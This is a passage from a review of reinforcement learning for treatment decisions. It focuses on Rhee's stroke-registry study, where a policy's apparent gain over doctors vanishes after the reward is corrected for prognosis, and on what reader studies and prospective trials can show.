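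The paper reports a more encouraging result for patients whose condition was improving quickly but unevenly. In this group, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 by weighted importance sampling, compared with −3.01 for the supervised model and −3.41 for the clinicians. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning may help some groups more than others. But random doses scored −3.14, again better than the clinicians, so the estimator was still unreliable in this group.

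### A stroke study in which the improvement disappeared

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) tried to address these problems with a better estimator and a bigger dataset, a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients. The main analysis covered the 44,894 who were admitted to one of 20 hospitals after national guidelines changed in 2018. The task was to choose drugs that prevent further clots, with or without a statin, in the acute phase and again at discharge. Doctors chose one of the six options, a combination of two antiplatelet drugs, for 59% of patients.

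The outcome was the patient's score at three months on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward was the negative of this score divided by 6, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery.

Importance sampling was useless here, with an effective sample size of only 0.21%. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which learns action values for one fixed policy $\pi$:

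$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

Fitted Q-evaluation uses the same equation as Q-learning, except that the next treatment is the one the policy would choose, not the one with the highest estimated value. Always taking the highest estimate favours treatments whose values are overestimated by chance. In about 450 training runs, the algorithms' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

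In a first comparison, none of five types of algorithm showed a clear improvement over the doctors. Rhee then examined one of them, conservative Q-learning, under different rewards. The gains below are the policy's estimated value minus the doctors'.

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 | 0.048 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.0002 |
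| Three-month outcome corrected for prognosis | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 | 0.132 |
| Outcome and early deterioration both corrected | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 | 0.291 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 | 0.001 |
| One-year outcome corrected for prognosis | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 | 0.843 |

The second row could easily have become the headline of a paper. It even passed a common test for hidden confounding, the E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain a result. The E-value was about 18, so only an extremely strong hidden factor could have produced the gain. (Rhee had to use an approximate conversion to calculate it.)

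Rhee attributes the problem to the reward. A patient's condition at three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and severity also affects which drugs doctors choose. The value model can then credit a treatment with the good prognosis of the patients who tend to receive it. Severity is in the record and enters the estimate through the reward, so an E-value, which concerns hidden factors, doesn't test for this problem.

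To correct the reward, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's three-month score from 743 baseline features, with no information about treatment. The model explained about 70% of the variation in outcomes. The corrected reward is

$$r=-\frac{Y-\hat f(x_0)}{6}$$

where $Y$ is the actual score and $\hat f(x_0)$ is the predicted one. Suppose one patient has a predicted score of 4 and ends at 3, while another has a predicted score of 1 and ends at 2. Their uncorrected rewards are −0.50 and −0.33, so the second course looks better. The corrected rewards are +0.17 and −0.17, which favour the first patient, who did better than expected.

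Correcting both parts of the reward reduced the policy's estimated gain over the doctors from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which was no longer statistically significant. Correcting only the three-month outcome lowered the estimate to −0.0065, which would make the policy worse than the doctors. Also correcting the early-deterioration penalty raised it to 0.0025, though this increase could be due to chance.

Two analyses that did not use reinforcement learning had similar results. One fitted separate outcome models for different treatments, and its estimated benefit shrank by 75% after the correction, and by 90% among the 9,900 patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. The other directly compared repeat strokes in 32,583 patients and found no significant reduction for any of the treatments. Hospitals whose doctors disagreed more with the policy had also appeared to have more to gain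 from it, but this pattern disappeared after the correction.

### How much the correction proves

The correction subtracts a prediction that depends only on the patient's condition at admission. This shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so if the estimates were exact, the difference between two fixed policies would not change. The gain disappeared after the correction, which suggests that the value model had not properly separated the effects of severity from those of treatment.

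The corrected reward also drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for near-complete recovery, and these changes alone may lead the policy to recommend different drugs. The correction may also remove some real treatment benefit, if baseline features partly predict which drug a patient will get. Rhee puts an upper bound of 27% on this loss. A loss of that size would raise the estimate with the corrected outcome from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still small. Rhee describes the correction as a diagnostic test, not as proof of what the treatments do.

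The improvement was tiny even before the correction. Rhee uses one point on the Rankin scale as the smallest clinically important difference, which equals 0.167 on the reward scale. The largest gain for the three-month outcome was 0.0101, about 6% of that. With tens of thousands of patients, a difference can be statistically significant but too small for anyone to notice.

The result also leaves open whether some policy could improve stroke care. The specialist hospitals in the study mostly followed the guidelines, and more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots) received anticoagulants, so there may have been little left to improve. The study barely tested reinforcement learning's main advantage, planning over a sequence of changing states, because 98.3% of the recorded features stayed the same between the two decisions.

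Rhee turned the analysis into a six-step checklist, which includes fitted Q-evaluation, a corrected reward and at least one analysis that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Three widely cited clinical studies, including the AI Clinician study, did not report fitted Q-evaluation or a corrected reward. Their results may still be right, but nobody knows how much of their reported improvement would remain under the same test. The checklist is based on a single registry and needs testing on others.

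### Studies of clinicians' decisions

In a reader study, clinicians assess the cases themselves, so researchers do not have to estimate what they would have done. In the skin-cancer study described earlier, dermatologists diagnosed more images correctly with advice from a reward-trained model. Each image had a known diagnosis against which the researchers could check the dermatologists' answers.

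Dosing decisions have no such set of known correct answers. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment on how the AI Clinician's advice affects prescriptions, using 24 patient scenarios. Experts selected 12 of them to cover different levels of agreement with past practice. In some, the system's doses of both fluid and vasopressor were similar to what doctors had given, and in others only one was. This design can show whether doctors move towards unusual advice as readily as familiar advice, but not whether they should.

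### Trials with patients

Only a prospective study can show what happens when clinicians use a policy. Zhao recommends three stages. A hospital can first run the system silently, recording its recommendations without showing them to anyone. The hospital can then give clinicians limited advice from the system, and finally compare patients treated with and without it. The silent stage is safe and can reveal missing data or impossible doses, but it can't show a benefit to patients because no treatment changes.

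Zhao's review found few prospective evaluations, and the outcomes of healthcare studies were too varied to combine into one overall estimate. Randomised studies are more common for phone apps that send health advice. In a micro-randomised trial, for example, the app repeatedly randomises whether each person gets a message, so researchers can measure whether messages lead to more walking over the next few hours. This provides good evidence about short-term behaviour, but little evidence about whether a policy can choose drugs better than a doctor.

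*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a trial of RL-DITR, a system that recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The primary endpoint was the change in average daily blood glucose, which fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The feasibility trial had no comparison group, so it didn't test whether the system outperformed doctors. Blood glucose often falls in hospital anyway, because patients eat regular meals and staff monitor them more closely.

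None of the sepsis and stroke studies in this section assigned patients to a learned policy. If the AI Clinician's retrospective estimate were right, a trial would need around 220 patients per group to detect the fall in hospital mortality from 16.4% to about 8%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a more believable fall of two percentage points would take about 5,100 per group.

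The number of patients needed also depends on how often clinicians follow the advice. If they followed it only part of the time and this halved the benefit, the trial of the larger effect would need about 1,000 patients per group instead of 220. It would then measure the benefit of giving clinicians the advice, which a hospital would want to know before buying the system, but not how well the policy would do if clinicians always followed it.
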